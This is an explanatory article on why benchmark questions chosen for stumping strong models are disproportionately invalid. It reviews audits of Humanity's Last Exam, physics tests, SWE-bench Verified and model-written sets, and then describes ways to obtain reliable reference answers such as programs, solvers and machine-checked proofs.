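Harder questions are also more likely to be flawed, as with the problems that Llama-3.3-70B wrote on its own weakest concepts. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) states that a model that writes both questions and answers has to be stronger than the solver if its answers are to be right on questions the solver finds hard. When the two are equally strong, a question slightly too hard for the solver is probably too hard for the model that wrote it.

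Models that check answers have the same trouble. *Variation in Verification* (2025) studied models that judged other models' solutions and sometimes worked out their own reference answers. These reference answers were wrong more often on harder problems. When a checker rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, its own reference answer was wrong 39.1% of the time.

Asking for harder questions doesn't always raise the invalid share of failures, because the target also fails more of the valid questions. Suppose harder questions double f, the failure rate on valid questions, from 10 to 20%. If the base error rate also doubles, from 6 to 12%, the invalid share barely changes, from 38 to 39%. If the error rate triples to 18%, the share rises to 51%, and if it stays at 6%, the share falls to 23%. An evaluator who makes a set harder therefore needs to measure the error rate again.

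### When the target shares the generator's mistake

The selection effect weakens when the target makes the same mistake as the generator. Suppose a generator mistakes 51 for a prime number, asks how many primes lie between 50 and 60, and records the answer 3. The correct answer is 2 (53 and 59). A target with the same misconception also answers 3 and is marked correct, even though the question is invalid and the target doesn't know the answer.

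Mistakes that the target shares with the generator lower g in the formula. If the target reproduces the reference answer on half of the invalid questions, g is 50%, and the failures consist of 30 invalid questions and 94 valid ones. If g drops below f, invalid questions make up a smaller share of the failures than of the original set. When g is 5%, only 3 of the 97 failures (3%) are invalid, but the target has received credit on 57 invalid questions. The search also can't find weaknesses that come from false beliefs the target shares with the generator.

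A better target model can score lower because of these questions. Suppose model A shares half of the generator's mistakes and fails 10% of valid questions, while model B shares almost none (g is 95%) and fails 8% of valid questions. A fails 124 of the 1,000 questions and B fails 132.

Existing benchmarks contain signs of shared mistakes. For GSM8K and three other sets, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* found that the share of defective questions was larger than frontier models' reported error rates, so the models must have been getting credit on some of the defective questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found that one reward model (a model that scores responses to guide training) agreed with 78% of the wrong labels the audit detected, compared with 38% for similar models. In the formula, g was therefore 22% for that model and 62% for the others.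 The audit's explanation is that the model may have seen the benchmark in training or been tuned too closely to it.

More capable models can also reproduce wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that larger image classifiers reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones. In Guo's data, a typical classifier failed on only about half of the mislabeled ImageNet images. The figures for the strictest search imply that all 66 classifiers failed on only about a fifth of them, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labeled images. These classifiers had learned from labels like those in the test, so they may share more mistakes with the test labels than a language model shares with an unrelated question generator.

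Checks that start from failures miss questions where the solver makes the same mistake as the author. In Xu, Jin and colleagues' *MathDuels* (2026), 19 models write mathematics problems for one another, and a separate model checks a problem only if at least one solver disagrees with its author's answer. For about 39% of the problems in the final set, the other 18 models all agreed with the author. If the author's answer to one of these was wrong, every solver had made the same mistake and the problem wasn't checked. That is unlikely with 18 solvers from several companies, but much more likely with one solver from the same family as the author.

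Tang and colleagues tested how a model ranks as a judge on items it wrote itself. GPT-5.5 wrote their items and ranked second of 21 judges. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the items instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order. Shared mistakes could explain part of this, but a model may also find it easier to recognize flaws it planted itself.

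## What audits of the hardest questions found

If the selection argument is right, experts who review the questions that strong models fail should find many invalid ones, and the share should grow as models improve. Several groups have now done such reviews, mostly of human-written rather than model-generated questions. In some test sets, the builders had kept only questions that models failed. In others, only the auditors used model failures to select questions.

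### Humanity's Last Exam

Nearly 1,000 academics and other specialists wrote the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The submission system tried each question on up to six leading models. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed and went to human reviewers; the public exam contains 2,500. The reviewers held graduate degrees in their fields, but they did not have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

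In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, reported that 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with peer-reviewed research. According to Ríos (2025), *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, FutureHouse checked 321 questions using its own agent, Crow, and some independent specialists. The literature contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%, and the remaining 20% were "nuanced", meaning that the verdict depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions.

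One disputed question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever existed, that it is probably a solid, and that published figures for the noble gases on Earth leave it out. The reference answer to another question is that adult snakeflies feed on nectar, but FutureHouse could find no good source for that. This objection is weaker because the question's writer may have known of a paper that the auditors missed.

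FutureHouse had an interest in the result. Its audit relied on its own agent and so also advertised it, and wrong reference answers lower the agent's score on the exam. Checking against the literature is also biased against questions that draw on a contributor's unpublished laboratory experience, a kind of question the exam's organizers wanted to include.

For their own audit, Phan and colleagues had reviewers from leading US universities read a sample of 300 questions, and the question writers could answer any objection. The team removed or revised questions with the kinds of fault the reviewers found, then repeated the audit on a new sample of 300. In that second sample, the experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. For a subset in biology, chemistry and health, the disagreement rate was about 18%.

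The 18% figure counts disagreements under a process with several reviewers and a reply from the question's writer. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had not considered. If one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, the figure would rise to 25%, about the bottom of FutureHouse's range. The counting rule therefore probably explains much of the gap, though the two estimates also used different subsets of questions. The exam's organizers had an interest in the result, and the writers who answered objections were defending their own questions.

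Neither audit covered the questions that models had answered correctly at submission, so neither can measure how far the failure rule raised the error rate. But a low error rate among the submissions would have been enough. The models failed about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, or 19%. If they failed every invalid question and the reviewers removed none of these, an error rate of only 3% among the attempts would have produced the 15.4%. The reviewers must have removed some, so the real rate was probably higher. (The calculation is rough, because a contributor could revise a question and try again.)

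When the exam came out, the best model that Phan and colleagues tested got 13.4% right. Models failed nearly all the questions, so invalid questions made up about the same share of their failures as of the whole exam. By the autumn of 2026, models were answering about half of the physics questions correctly, and invalid questions made up a much larger share of their failures.

### What the strongest models still miss in physics

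Ansari and colleagues collected the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt in four physics tests, and had physicists decide what was at fault in each case. People wrote all the questions. Earlier models had failed the questions in HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, before it was published. The other three tests draw on existing exercises and exams.

| Test | Questions in the sample | Failed every time | Faulty question or reference answer | Correct answer rejected | Real failure |
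|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| All four | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 apparent failures (5%) were real errors by the model. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the false failures came from graders that compare expressions by fixed rules. On HLE-Physics, the LLM judge rarely rejected a correct answer, and the false failures came from flawed questions and reference answers.

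The 86 faulty questions are 43% of the HLE-Physics sample, nearly three times the 15.4% that Phan and colleagues estimated for the whole exam. Physics questions may be faulty more often than questions in other subjects. The physicists also had the model's responses to compare with the reference answers, which makes a wrong reference answer easier to spot but could bias their judgment. The two teams may also have treated unstated assumptions differently.

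The physicists also audited two tests that specialists had written from scratch, reading every question in the audit set whether or not the model had failed it. They found faults in 30 of 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and in 21 of 56 in CritPt, which covers frontier research topics. These base error rates for expert-written questions are much higher than those measured for most model-written sets, but the questions are also far harder and the physicists read them more closely.

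In CMT-Benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol also got credit on at least about a third of its attempts at faulty questions. It scored 61% before any repairs, so its failures were equivalent to missing 19 or 20 questions, while 30 questions were faulty. The table's counts of faulty questions come only from failures, so they are minimums.

On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47 to 79% after an audit removed faulty questions that the model had failed. The audit left in any faulty questions that the model had passed, so the corrected score may be somewhat too high.

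Most of GPT-5.6-Sol's apparent failures on CritPt had little to do with the problem statements. The testing company Artificial Analysis had reported that the model scored 32% on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues did not have the official reference answers, so their physicists derived new ones for 56 of the problems. Graded against these, with the problem statements unchanged, the model scored 83%. Either many official answers are wrong or the official grading rejects many correct responses, and an outsider can't tell which without seeing the official answers.

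Some real failures remained after the corrections. On 45 questions across the six tests, GPT-5.6-Sol gave at most one accepted answer in four attempts. In all four attempts at a question about a projectile that explodes in flight, the model applied the rule that the fragments' center of mass stays on the original path to the places where the fragments land. But the rule describes the fragments at a single moment, and they can land at different times. On another question, the model copied a minus sign in three attempts from a published paper that calculates a related but different quantity. Failures like these could be useful to an evaluator because they show the model using a correct result where its conditions do not hold.

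### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its change satisfies tests it has not seen. People wrote the reports and the tests, but not to test models. The set had already been cleaned once, in 2024, when software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version, with three engineers on each task, and OpenAI kept these 500.

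OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) so flawed that even the best programmer would find them extremely difficult or impossible.

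In 49 of the tasks, the hidden tests rejected correct programs over implementation details. One task is to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the bug report. A correct fix that uses a different name fails with an import error.

In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the task description didn't mention. One of these tasks comes from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three bugs. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed. The remaining 7 tasks had other flaws.

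The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full set. If all of them were impossible, the maximum score would be 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9% when OpenAI published the audit, up from 74.9% six months earlier. A model with that score fails 95 or 96 tasks. If it failed all 82 flawed ones, they would make up 86% of its failures, and only 13 or 14 would be the model's own errors.

The true figure is probably lower, because models pass some flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the task does not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework in question. If a model with a score of 80.9% solved 31 of the 82 flawed tasks, the other 51 would make up about 53% of its failures.

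A target model that has memorized the test fails invalid questions less often, as does one that makes the same mistake as the question's author. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task text, for at least some tasks. On a flawed task, a model that remembers the solution can look better than a more capable one that has never seen it.

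Nobody audited the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. The model's solutions are good evidence that these tasks can be solved, though some of the tests may be too lenient. If all 362 are sound, selecting the tasks that o3 struggled with raised the flawed share from 16% to 59%. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models' failures are not real, but here it was also reporting faults in a set it had cleaned itself. It recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but a later OpenAI audit found the same kinds of flaw there.

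### RankJudge, a set written by a model

RankJudge is closer to the generate, test and keep loop than the other sets whose hardest questions have been audited for errors, because a model wrote it. Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant about the same document, with a single flaw planted in one turn of one conversation. An LLM judge gets credit for a pair only if it names the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw, and the type of flaw from a list of seven. The reference answer is easy to produce because the generator chooses the flaw before writing the text. But the flaw may not come out as planned, or the text may contain a second one.

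GPT-5.5 also checked the pairs, and 821 of 1,200 passed. The researchers then removed the pairs on which all 21 judges agreed, leaving 703, and read a random sample of 120. They classed 17 of these (14%) as ambiguous or mislabeled. Given the sample size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 22%. The sample covered the whole range of difficulty, but the flawed pairs were concentrated among those the judges found hardest.

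In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately on equal numbers of pairs from three bands of difficulty, and tested each version on pairs they had found to be sound. The version trained on pairs from the easiest 60% scored more than twice as high as the one trained on pairs from the hardest 20%. This also suggests that the hardest pairs contain more wrong labels, though a small model may learn less from hard pairs even when they are sound.

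Tang and colleagues removed the 17 flawed pairs, then the hardest 5% of the rest (34 pairs), and published the remaining 652. If the audited sample was representative, about 83 of the 583 unread pairs were also flawed. Even if all 34 dropped pairs were among them, about 50 flawed pairs would remain in the published set, or about 8%.

When the researchers put the hardest 5% back, the ranking of the 21 judges barely changed. The rank correlation was at least 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match, and the top ten stayed the same. The 34 pairs are a small part of the set, and the judges' abilities are far apart, so a few unfair questions have little effect on the order.

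Guo found a similar pattern in ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that a classifier got wrong under all 324 ways of cropping them. In the half of the set that comes from ImageNet, 32% of the images have no correct label among the accepted answers. On a sample from the whole set, correcting the labels raised the best model's accuracy by about 10 points, but the models ranked in much the same order (the rank correlation was 0.90, on a stricter scale than Tang and colleagues used).

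Stable rankings do not help much when an evaluator wants a list of weaknesses. The 34 pairs barely affect RankJudge's leaderboard, but they are the ones that the most judges failed, so they would appear first in a search for failures.

### What was left after cleaning

These audits could suggest that strong models have almost no real failures left on older tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* helps check this because its researchers cleaned fifteen such tests and then examined what models still got wrong. They gave each question to several models and read every question that at least one model missed. They replaced wrong reference answers, removed badly written questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. The researchers used model failures to choose which questions to read, but the original tests had not been built that way.

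The share of the models' errors that came from faulty questions varied widely. It was 93% on SingleEq (simple word problems), 77% on SVAMP (arithmetic problems), 48% on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), 10% on the Winograd set (working out what a pronoun refers to) and 5% on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions. Most errors on an old, saturated test can still be real failures, so an evaluator has to measure the share for each test.

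The GSM8K figures can be used to check the selection formula. The researchers found 27 faulty questions in a sample of 300, and models made an average of 10.1 errors before the cleaning and 5.2 after it. About 5 errors per model therefore fell on the faulty questions, a failure rate of about 18%, compared with less than 2% on the sound questions. Faulty questions were 9% of the sample but about half of the failures, even though models usually passed them. The worked examples in which the target fails 95% of invalid questions are therefore more extreme than they need to be.

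Some of the remaining failures were surprisingly basic. In one Winograd question, stirring coffee with a pen turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and the model has to say what "it" refers to. Most of the models tested, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, chose the pen instead of the coffee. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so these results are weak evidence about current models, but the researchers' method of confirming the failures is still useful.

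When the researchers noticed what looked like a pattern in the errors, they wrote a program to produce more questions of the same form. Three models had named the earlier of two events when asked which happened second, and they did so on more than 85% of the new questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that was already a whole number, for example giving 738 buses when 4,422 students needed exactly 737. It made this mistake on 20% of new problems whose answer was a prime number. A fault in one question would not carry over to dozens of new ones with computed answers, so a failure that recurs on them is very likely a real model error.

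Cleaning can also introduce errors. The researchers compared their work on 100 of the MMLU questions with MMLU-Redux, a separate correction by human experts. The two matched on all but one question, where an MMLU-Redux expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Guo measured how cleaning changes a test set built from model failures. He took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong and tested 36 other models on them. Their accuracy was 22%, and about half of their errors were on images with wrong labels. He then kept only the 444 images that two independent relabelings agreed showed only the labeled object. Accuracy on these rose to 44%, so the models still got more than half of them wrong.

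*Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-centered language model, applied a similar rule to 15 test sets with 69,168 questions in all, but used models instead of human readers. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each independently reviewed every question that at least one strong model had missed. The Jais developers then removed 3,634 questions, or 5.3% of the total. The share removed ranged from 0.6% for a set on Arabic culture to 18.2% for MedAraBench, a medical set. In a set about inheritance, the faulty questions usually had several correct or overlapping options.

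These percentages are shares of all questions rather than of the questions models failed, so they look much less severe than the physics results. If the strong models had together missed a quarter of the questions, the 5.3% would equal 21% of the questions they missed.

### Searches that produced fewer invalid questions

*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) is weaker evidence that failure searches are unreliable than people who cite it suggest. It tested automatic attacks, programs that alter a sentence until a model changes its answer, on sentences from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests labeled by people. For most attacks, it discarded more than 85% of the examples that had fooled a model. But around 60 to 80% of examples were removed for low transferability, meaning that they did not also fool other models. The usual summary, that about 90% of the altered examples were invalid or ambiguous,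 leaves out this distinction.

Most of the examples that fooled only one model were probably valid questions that exposed a quirk of that model. If an alteration had changed the meaning of a sentence and made its label wrong, other models would usually have been marked wrong too. People judged the remaining 20 to 40% of the examples, and the figures imply that they rejected between a quarter and three quarters of those. That error rate is very high, but it applies only to examples that several models had failed, and requiring several models to fail tends to collect invalid questions.

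Other searches for hard questions produced fairly clean sets. AdVQA consists of questions about pictures that people wrote to fool a model. Guo expected it to contain more disputed answers than VQA v2, an ordinary test of the same kind, but found fewer (10.5% against 19.2%). He attributes this to AdVQA's builders removing questions that annotators judged invalid. A similar review worked less well for ImageNet-Hard, where many wrong labels remained after its builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels.

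A generator that makes few mistakes would also avoid the problem. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) presents FLAME, a system in which several models write problems from textbooks by building a graph of the solution steps. The paper reports that this method significantly reduces errors in the reference answers. In the worked example where 6% of the questions are invalid, cutting that rate to 0.5% would lower the invalid share of failures from 38% to about 5%, although the share would rise again as the target improved.

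## Writing questions whose reference answers can be trusted

A generator that has to solve its own hard questions will get some of the answers wrong. An evaluator can avoid this by taking the answer from another source, such as a solution that existed before the question, a program, a document, a flaw planted on purpose, or a proof checked by computer. Each source helps prevent a different fault, but a question can still be ambiguous even when its reference answer is correct.

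### Starting from the solution

One method is for the generator to choose the answer, or the steps that lead to it, and then write a question to fit. A Rubik's cube scrambled by legal turns always has a solution, because reversing the turns solves it. Similarly, questions built this way have at least one answer if the steps are right.

A question written from a chosen answer may have a second correct answer. Suppose a generator picks the number 3 and writes, "If x² − 5x + 6 = 0, what is x?" The reference answer 3 is correct, but so is 2, and a target that answers 2 gets a zero. Because the generator writes the question with the solution in view, it can also leave out information that a reader would need. The incomplete problem statements in AutoCodeBench may have arisen this way.

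The method suits subjects where a solver reaches the answer through a chain of definite steps, such as mathematics, physics and finance. It doesn't help when the steps are in dispute.

### How FLAME builds a question

FLAME, described in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, applies this method to textbooks. Its developers used it to write 1,854 multiple-choice questions on machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance. A subject expert chooses the books, and the developers remove the end-of-chapter exercises so the system can't copy them.

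The designer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes and repairs the questions, and the verifier, Claude Opus 4.6, checks them. The developers picked models from different companies to reduce the risk of shared mistakes.

For each chapter, the designer first lists the concepts, procedures and theorems and how they depend on each other. It then builds a solution graph, in which each node is an intermediate result, such as a computed quantity, and each link is an operation from the chapter that turns one result into the next. Finally, it writes a question whose solution follows the graph, with four possible answers and a fifth option, "None of the above". The developers had earlier asked for questions directly from the chapter text, but many of those were only superficially related to it.

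Each question then goes through seven steps.

1. The designer looks for undefined symbols, unstated assumptions and missing numbers, and adds what a reader without the chapter would need.
2. The verifier checks that every step in the graph is correct, that the recorded answer follows from it, and that the other options are wrong. If not, one of the two models repairs the question. (The main text assigns the repair to the designer, the appendix to the verifier.)
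3. The designer cuts redundant wording.
4. The designer removes references to the textbook.
5. The designer checks that the question is clear, complete and free of contradictions.
6. The verifier judges the finished question, including whether exactly one option is correct.
7. If the question fails, the designer revises it using the verifier's report and sends it back to step 1. The system discards a question after three failed retries.

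The developers argue that checking a given solution's steps is easier and more reliable than solving the problem from scratch, and in step 2 they tell the verifier not to solve it independently. The drawback is that none of the seven steps, as described, requires a model to answer the finished question from the prompt alone, as the target will. The designer also shortens the prompt after the verifier has checked the graph, so step 6 has to catch any condition lost in editing.

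The verifier ultimately rejected few candidates. Of 2,080, 1,890 passed the final check on the first attempt, 116 passed after repair, and the system discarded 8 after the retries ran out. The published counts don't account for the other 66. A filter for near-duplicates removed about 150 more. Model fees totaled $515, or about 28 cents per finished question. The low rejection rate could mean that the designer is good or that the verifier is lenient, and only an outside check can distinguish the two.

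### What the inspection of FLAME can show

The developers had a PhD graduate in machine learning and a PhD student in finance each inspect a sample of questions from their own field. The experts solved each question themselves, compared their answer with the reference answer, and then read the recorded reasoning. This took 118 hours, or about 24 minutes per question. Most of the base error rates given earlier come from far less thorough checks.

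The experts inspected two samples from each set. One was a random tenth of the questions, and the other came from questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had failed. The table gives the number of wrong reference answers, with exact 95% intervals.

| Set | Random sample | Interval | Questions a top model failed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 of 100 | 0.6 to 8.5% | 1 of 15 | 0.2 to 31.9% |
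| Corporate finance | 0 of 80 | 0 to 4.5% | 0 of 47 | 0 to 7.5% |
| Personal finance | 0 of 22 | 0 to 15.4% | 1 of 26 | 0.1 to 19.6% |
| All three | 3 of 202 | 0.3 to 4.3% | 2 of 88 | 0.3 to 8.0% |

The developers compare their rates with error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU, two older tests written by people. Taken together, the random samples support the claim that FLAME has a lower error rate, since the top of their interval is below 5%. The machine learning sample alone doesn't support it, because its interval includes both figures. Finding no errors in 22 questions is weak evidence, because a set with 10% wrong answers would produce that result about 10% of the time.

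The samples of failed questions matter more to someone searching for weaknesses. The experts found only 2 wrong reference answers in 88 of these questions, although the selection formula predicts that such errors should be concentrated among the failures. But the two models whose failures defined this sample had also written and verified the questions. If Claude accepts a mistake that Gemini made in the solution graph, both are likely to repeat it when they answer the question. Their answers then match the wrong reference answer, so the question never enters the sample.

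The scores on the machine learning questions suggest that this happened. Gemini got every question right in 27 of the 40 topics, while GPT-5.4, which played no part in writing the questions, did so in 4. Judging by the topic scores, Gemini failed about 2% of the questions, or fewer than 20. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, the set contains about 29 wrong answers, and Gemini must have agreed with at least roughly ten of them. The 3% is uncertain, and at the bottom of its interval there would be only six wrong answers, all of which could be among the questions Gemini failed. Gemini may also be better at the subject than GPT-5.4. A sample of the questions that GPT-5.4 failed would have been a fairer test.

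In all three wrong answers in the random machine learning sample, the designer had applied a theorem or bound with a missing or incorrect constant, normalization or scaling factor. Such a step can look right to a verifier because the theorem is the right one. These errors probably also produce false failures. When the recorded value is off by a factor, the true value is probably not among the options, so a target that works it out is marked wrong for choosing "none of the above". Evaluating the formula numerically for a small case would catch many of these errors.

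### Computing the answer

For questions with a numerical answer, the generator can write a program and record its output, as AutoBencher's does for mathematics. Running the program rules out arithmetic errors, but the program may solve a different problem from the one in the prompt. Suppose the question is how many ways five people can sit around a round table. A program that counts every order of five people outputs 120, but the correct answer is 24 because, by the usual convention, seatings that differ only by rotation count as the same.

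A solver goes further by searching all the possibilities. If a puzzle has a limited number of possible positions, this search shows whether a solution exists and how many there are. It would have found both answers to the equation above. Solvers work well for logic puzzles, planning, scheduling and counting problems, but they must follow the same rules as the prompt, and the search becomes impractical when there are too many possibilities.

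Unlike a solver, a checker only tests a proposed answer against the rules. An evaluator with a checker can grade responses without a reference answer, so nobody has to solve a question before the test begins, and a question with no solution may go unnoticed.

### River crossings with no solution

This happened in a well-known Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles at increasing sizes. The paper reported that accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size and argued that the models had fundamental limits.

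In one of the puzzles, several actors, each with their own agent, had to cross a river in a boat that couldn't travel empty. No actor could be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless their own agent was there too. The boat had two seats when there were two or three pairs and three seats when there were more. A program replayed each model's list of moves and marked it wrong if a move broke the rules or if someone was left behind.

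*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a published reply, pointed out that a three-seat boat isn't enough to get six or more pairs across the river, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that nobody can solve. Lawsen relied on *River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018), a mathematical treatment of the equivalent jealous husbands puzzle, which dates from about the year 800. According to Efimova, two seats are enough for up to three pairs, four or five pairs need three seats, and six or more need four.

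A three-seat boat can't get six pairs across. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. The boat carries at most three agents, so the far bank can hold at most three pairs at this stage. Someone then has to bring the boat back. Sending back all the agents undoes the progress, and the only other legal choice is to send back one pair, which leaves two. After that, each trip can take one pair over, but another pair has to come back. The only way to make progress is for all the remaining agents to cross together. With five pairs, the three remaining agents fit in the boat, but with six pairs four remain, which is one too many.

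Running a solver would have shown at once that the puzzle has no solution with six pairs. Six pairs make 12 people, and each person and the boat can be on either of two banks, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 positions to search. The puzzle was solvable under the boat rule for up to five pairs, and the Apple team kept adding pairs without checking that a solution still existed.

Lawsen's reply needs care as a source. Claude Opus did most of the writing, Lawsen later corrected the token calculations, and The Decoder reports that Lawsen called it a joke full of errors. The reply also suggests that models lost marks for correctly recognizing impossible puzzles, but gives no example. Its objection about the boat is right, though, and Chan (2025) also raised it in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* after reproducing some of the study's other results.

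Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs from a revised version of their paper. In their response to critics, they describe a change in the "puzzle dynamics" without saying outright that the puzzles were impossible. They argue that their main finding still holds because most models already fail at three pairs, where the shortest solution has 11 moves. That defense is fair, since the three-pair puzzle has a solution and failures on it are real. But the original results for six or more pairs gave no information about the models.

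Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the puzzle using only solvable versions, with ten attempts at each. Their model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reliably solved a crossing with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat but did worst with five pairs and three seats. A four-seat boat can take two pairs over and bring one back, and repeating this moves any number of pairs. The solution for 100 pairs takes 197 trips but only repeats this step. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty even where the puzzle had a solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did not test the models in the Apple study, so their result doesn't show how those models would have done with a larger boat.

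Another of the four puzzles had solutions that were too long for the models to write out at its larger sizes. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks between pegs, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens (word fragments) per move, 15 disks require about 330,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks, but noted that the models began to fail at seven or eight, well within the limit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at about eight disks when they asked for only a few moves at a time. The limit therefore doesn't explain the failures on the smaller puzzles. An evaluator who raises a difficulty setting needs to check that a solution exists and that it fits in the space allowed for the response.

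*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) extends Apple's river-crossing puzzles. It confirms which combinations have no solution, matches the boat's capacity to the number of pairs, and uses search to find valid solutions.

### Documents, planted flaws and proofs

When an answer can't be computed, the generator can take it from a document, as AutoBencher does with Wikipedia articles. The answer then doesn't depend on the generator's memory. This suits history, law, medical guidelines and other subjects where an accepted text settles the answer. The text may be wrong or out of date, though, and the generator may misread it. The text may also give only one of several good answers. If an article's author blames a bank's collapse on bad loans, "Why did the bank collapse?" is still ambiguous, because another historian may blame the bank's directors. Adding "according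 to the 1932 inquiry" to the prompt removes the ambiguity, but the question then tests knowledge of the inquiry.

An evaluator can also plant a known flaw in a sound text or program and ask the target to find it, much as Tang and colleagues did for RankJudge. This method suits tests of proofreading, code review and grading. However, the altered text may not contain exactly the intended flaw. Tang and colleagues had a model check that the source document supported every factual claim outside the flawed turn, but this didn't catch every faulty pair. An evaluator can confirm a planted bug more reliably by checking that the program passes its tests before the insertion and fails them afterward.

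A machine-checked proof gives the strongest guarantee that a reference answer is correct. The generator states the answer as a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, and a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. The theorem can also state that the answer is unique. However, the proof doesn't guarantee that the formal statement matches the prompt. Suppose a prompt asks how many whole numbers n, counting from 0, satisfy n − 3 = 0. The answer is 1. In Lean, subtraction on these numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 3, 1 − 3 and 2 − 3 all equal 0. A generator that copies the equation directly can therefore produce a valid proof that the answer is 4. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the prompt. The method suits mathematics and exact claims about programs, but does little for subjects without formal definitions.

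### Matching the source to the subject

An evaluator can combine these sources, for example by building a question from a solution graph and then computing the final number with a program. The table lists a reasonable starting point for each subject.

| Subject | Source of the answer | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, counting and probability | Output of a program | The program answers a different reading of the prompt |
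| Logic puzzles, planning and scheduling | Exhaustive search by a solver | The solver's rules differ from the prompt's, or the solution is too long to write out |
| Textbook science and finance | Solution graph, with the final value computed by a program | A misapplied theorem that both models accept, or an assumption missing from the prompt |
| Programming | Output of a working program, used as hidden tests | The tests check something that the prompt omits |
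| Advanced mathematics | Machine-checked proof | The formal statement differs from the prompt |
| History, law and medical guidelines | A named and dated document | The document is wrong or outdated, or other answers are equally good |
| Proofreading, code review and grading | Planted flaw | The flaw doesn't appear as planned, or the text contains others |
| Research questions without an accepted solution | Several experts who answer independently | The experts disagree or share a mistake |

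## Rewarding a question writer for stumping a model

Each source of answers in the last section is separate from the target model, but some training systems have no such source. In these systems, a generator writes questions, a solver answers each one several times, and the solver's most common answer becomes the reference answer. Researchers call this answer a pseudo-label because nobody has checked it. The generator gets a reward for questions that are hard for the solver, so over many rounds it learns to write harder ones.

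Researchers built these systems mainly to train the solver, but several also measured how often the pseudo-labels were right as the questions got harder. Searching for hard test questions puts similar pressure on a generator, so these measurements are also useful to test builders.

### How the training loop works

*R-Zero* (2025) starts with no questions and has one copy of a model, the generator, write them for another copy, the solver. In each round, the generator trains first while the solver's weights stay fixed. Let c be the share of the solver's answers to a question that match its most common answer. The generator's reward is 1 − |2c − 1|, which is highest when c is 50%, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch.

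The generator then writes a new batch of questions for the solver to train on. The system filters these questions by agreement, then rewards the solver for matching the pseudo-labels.

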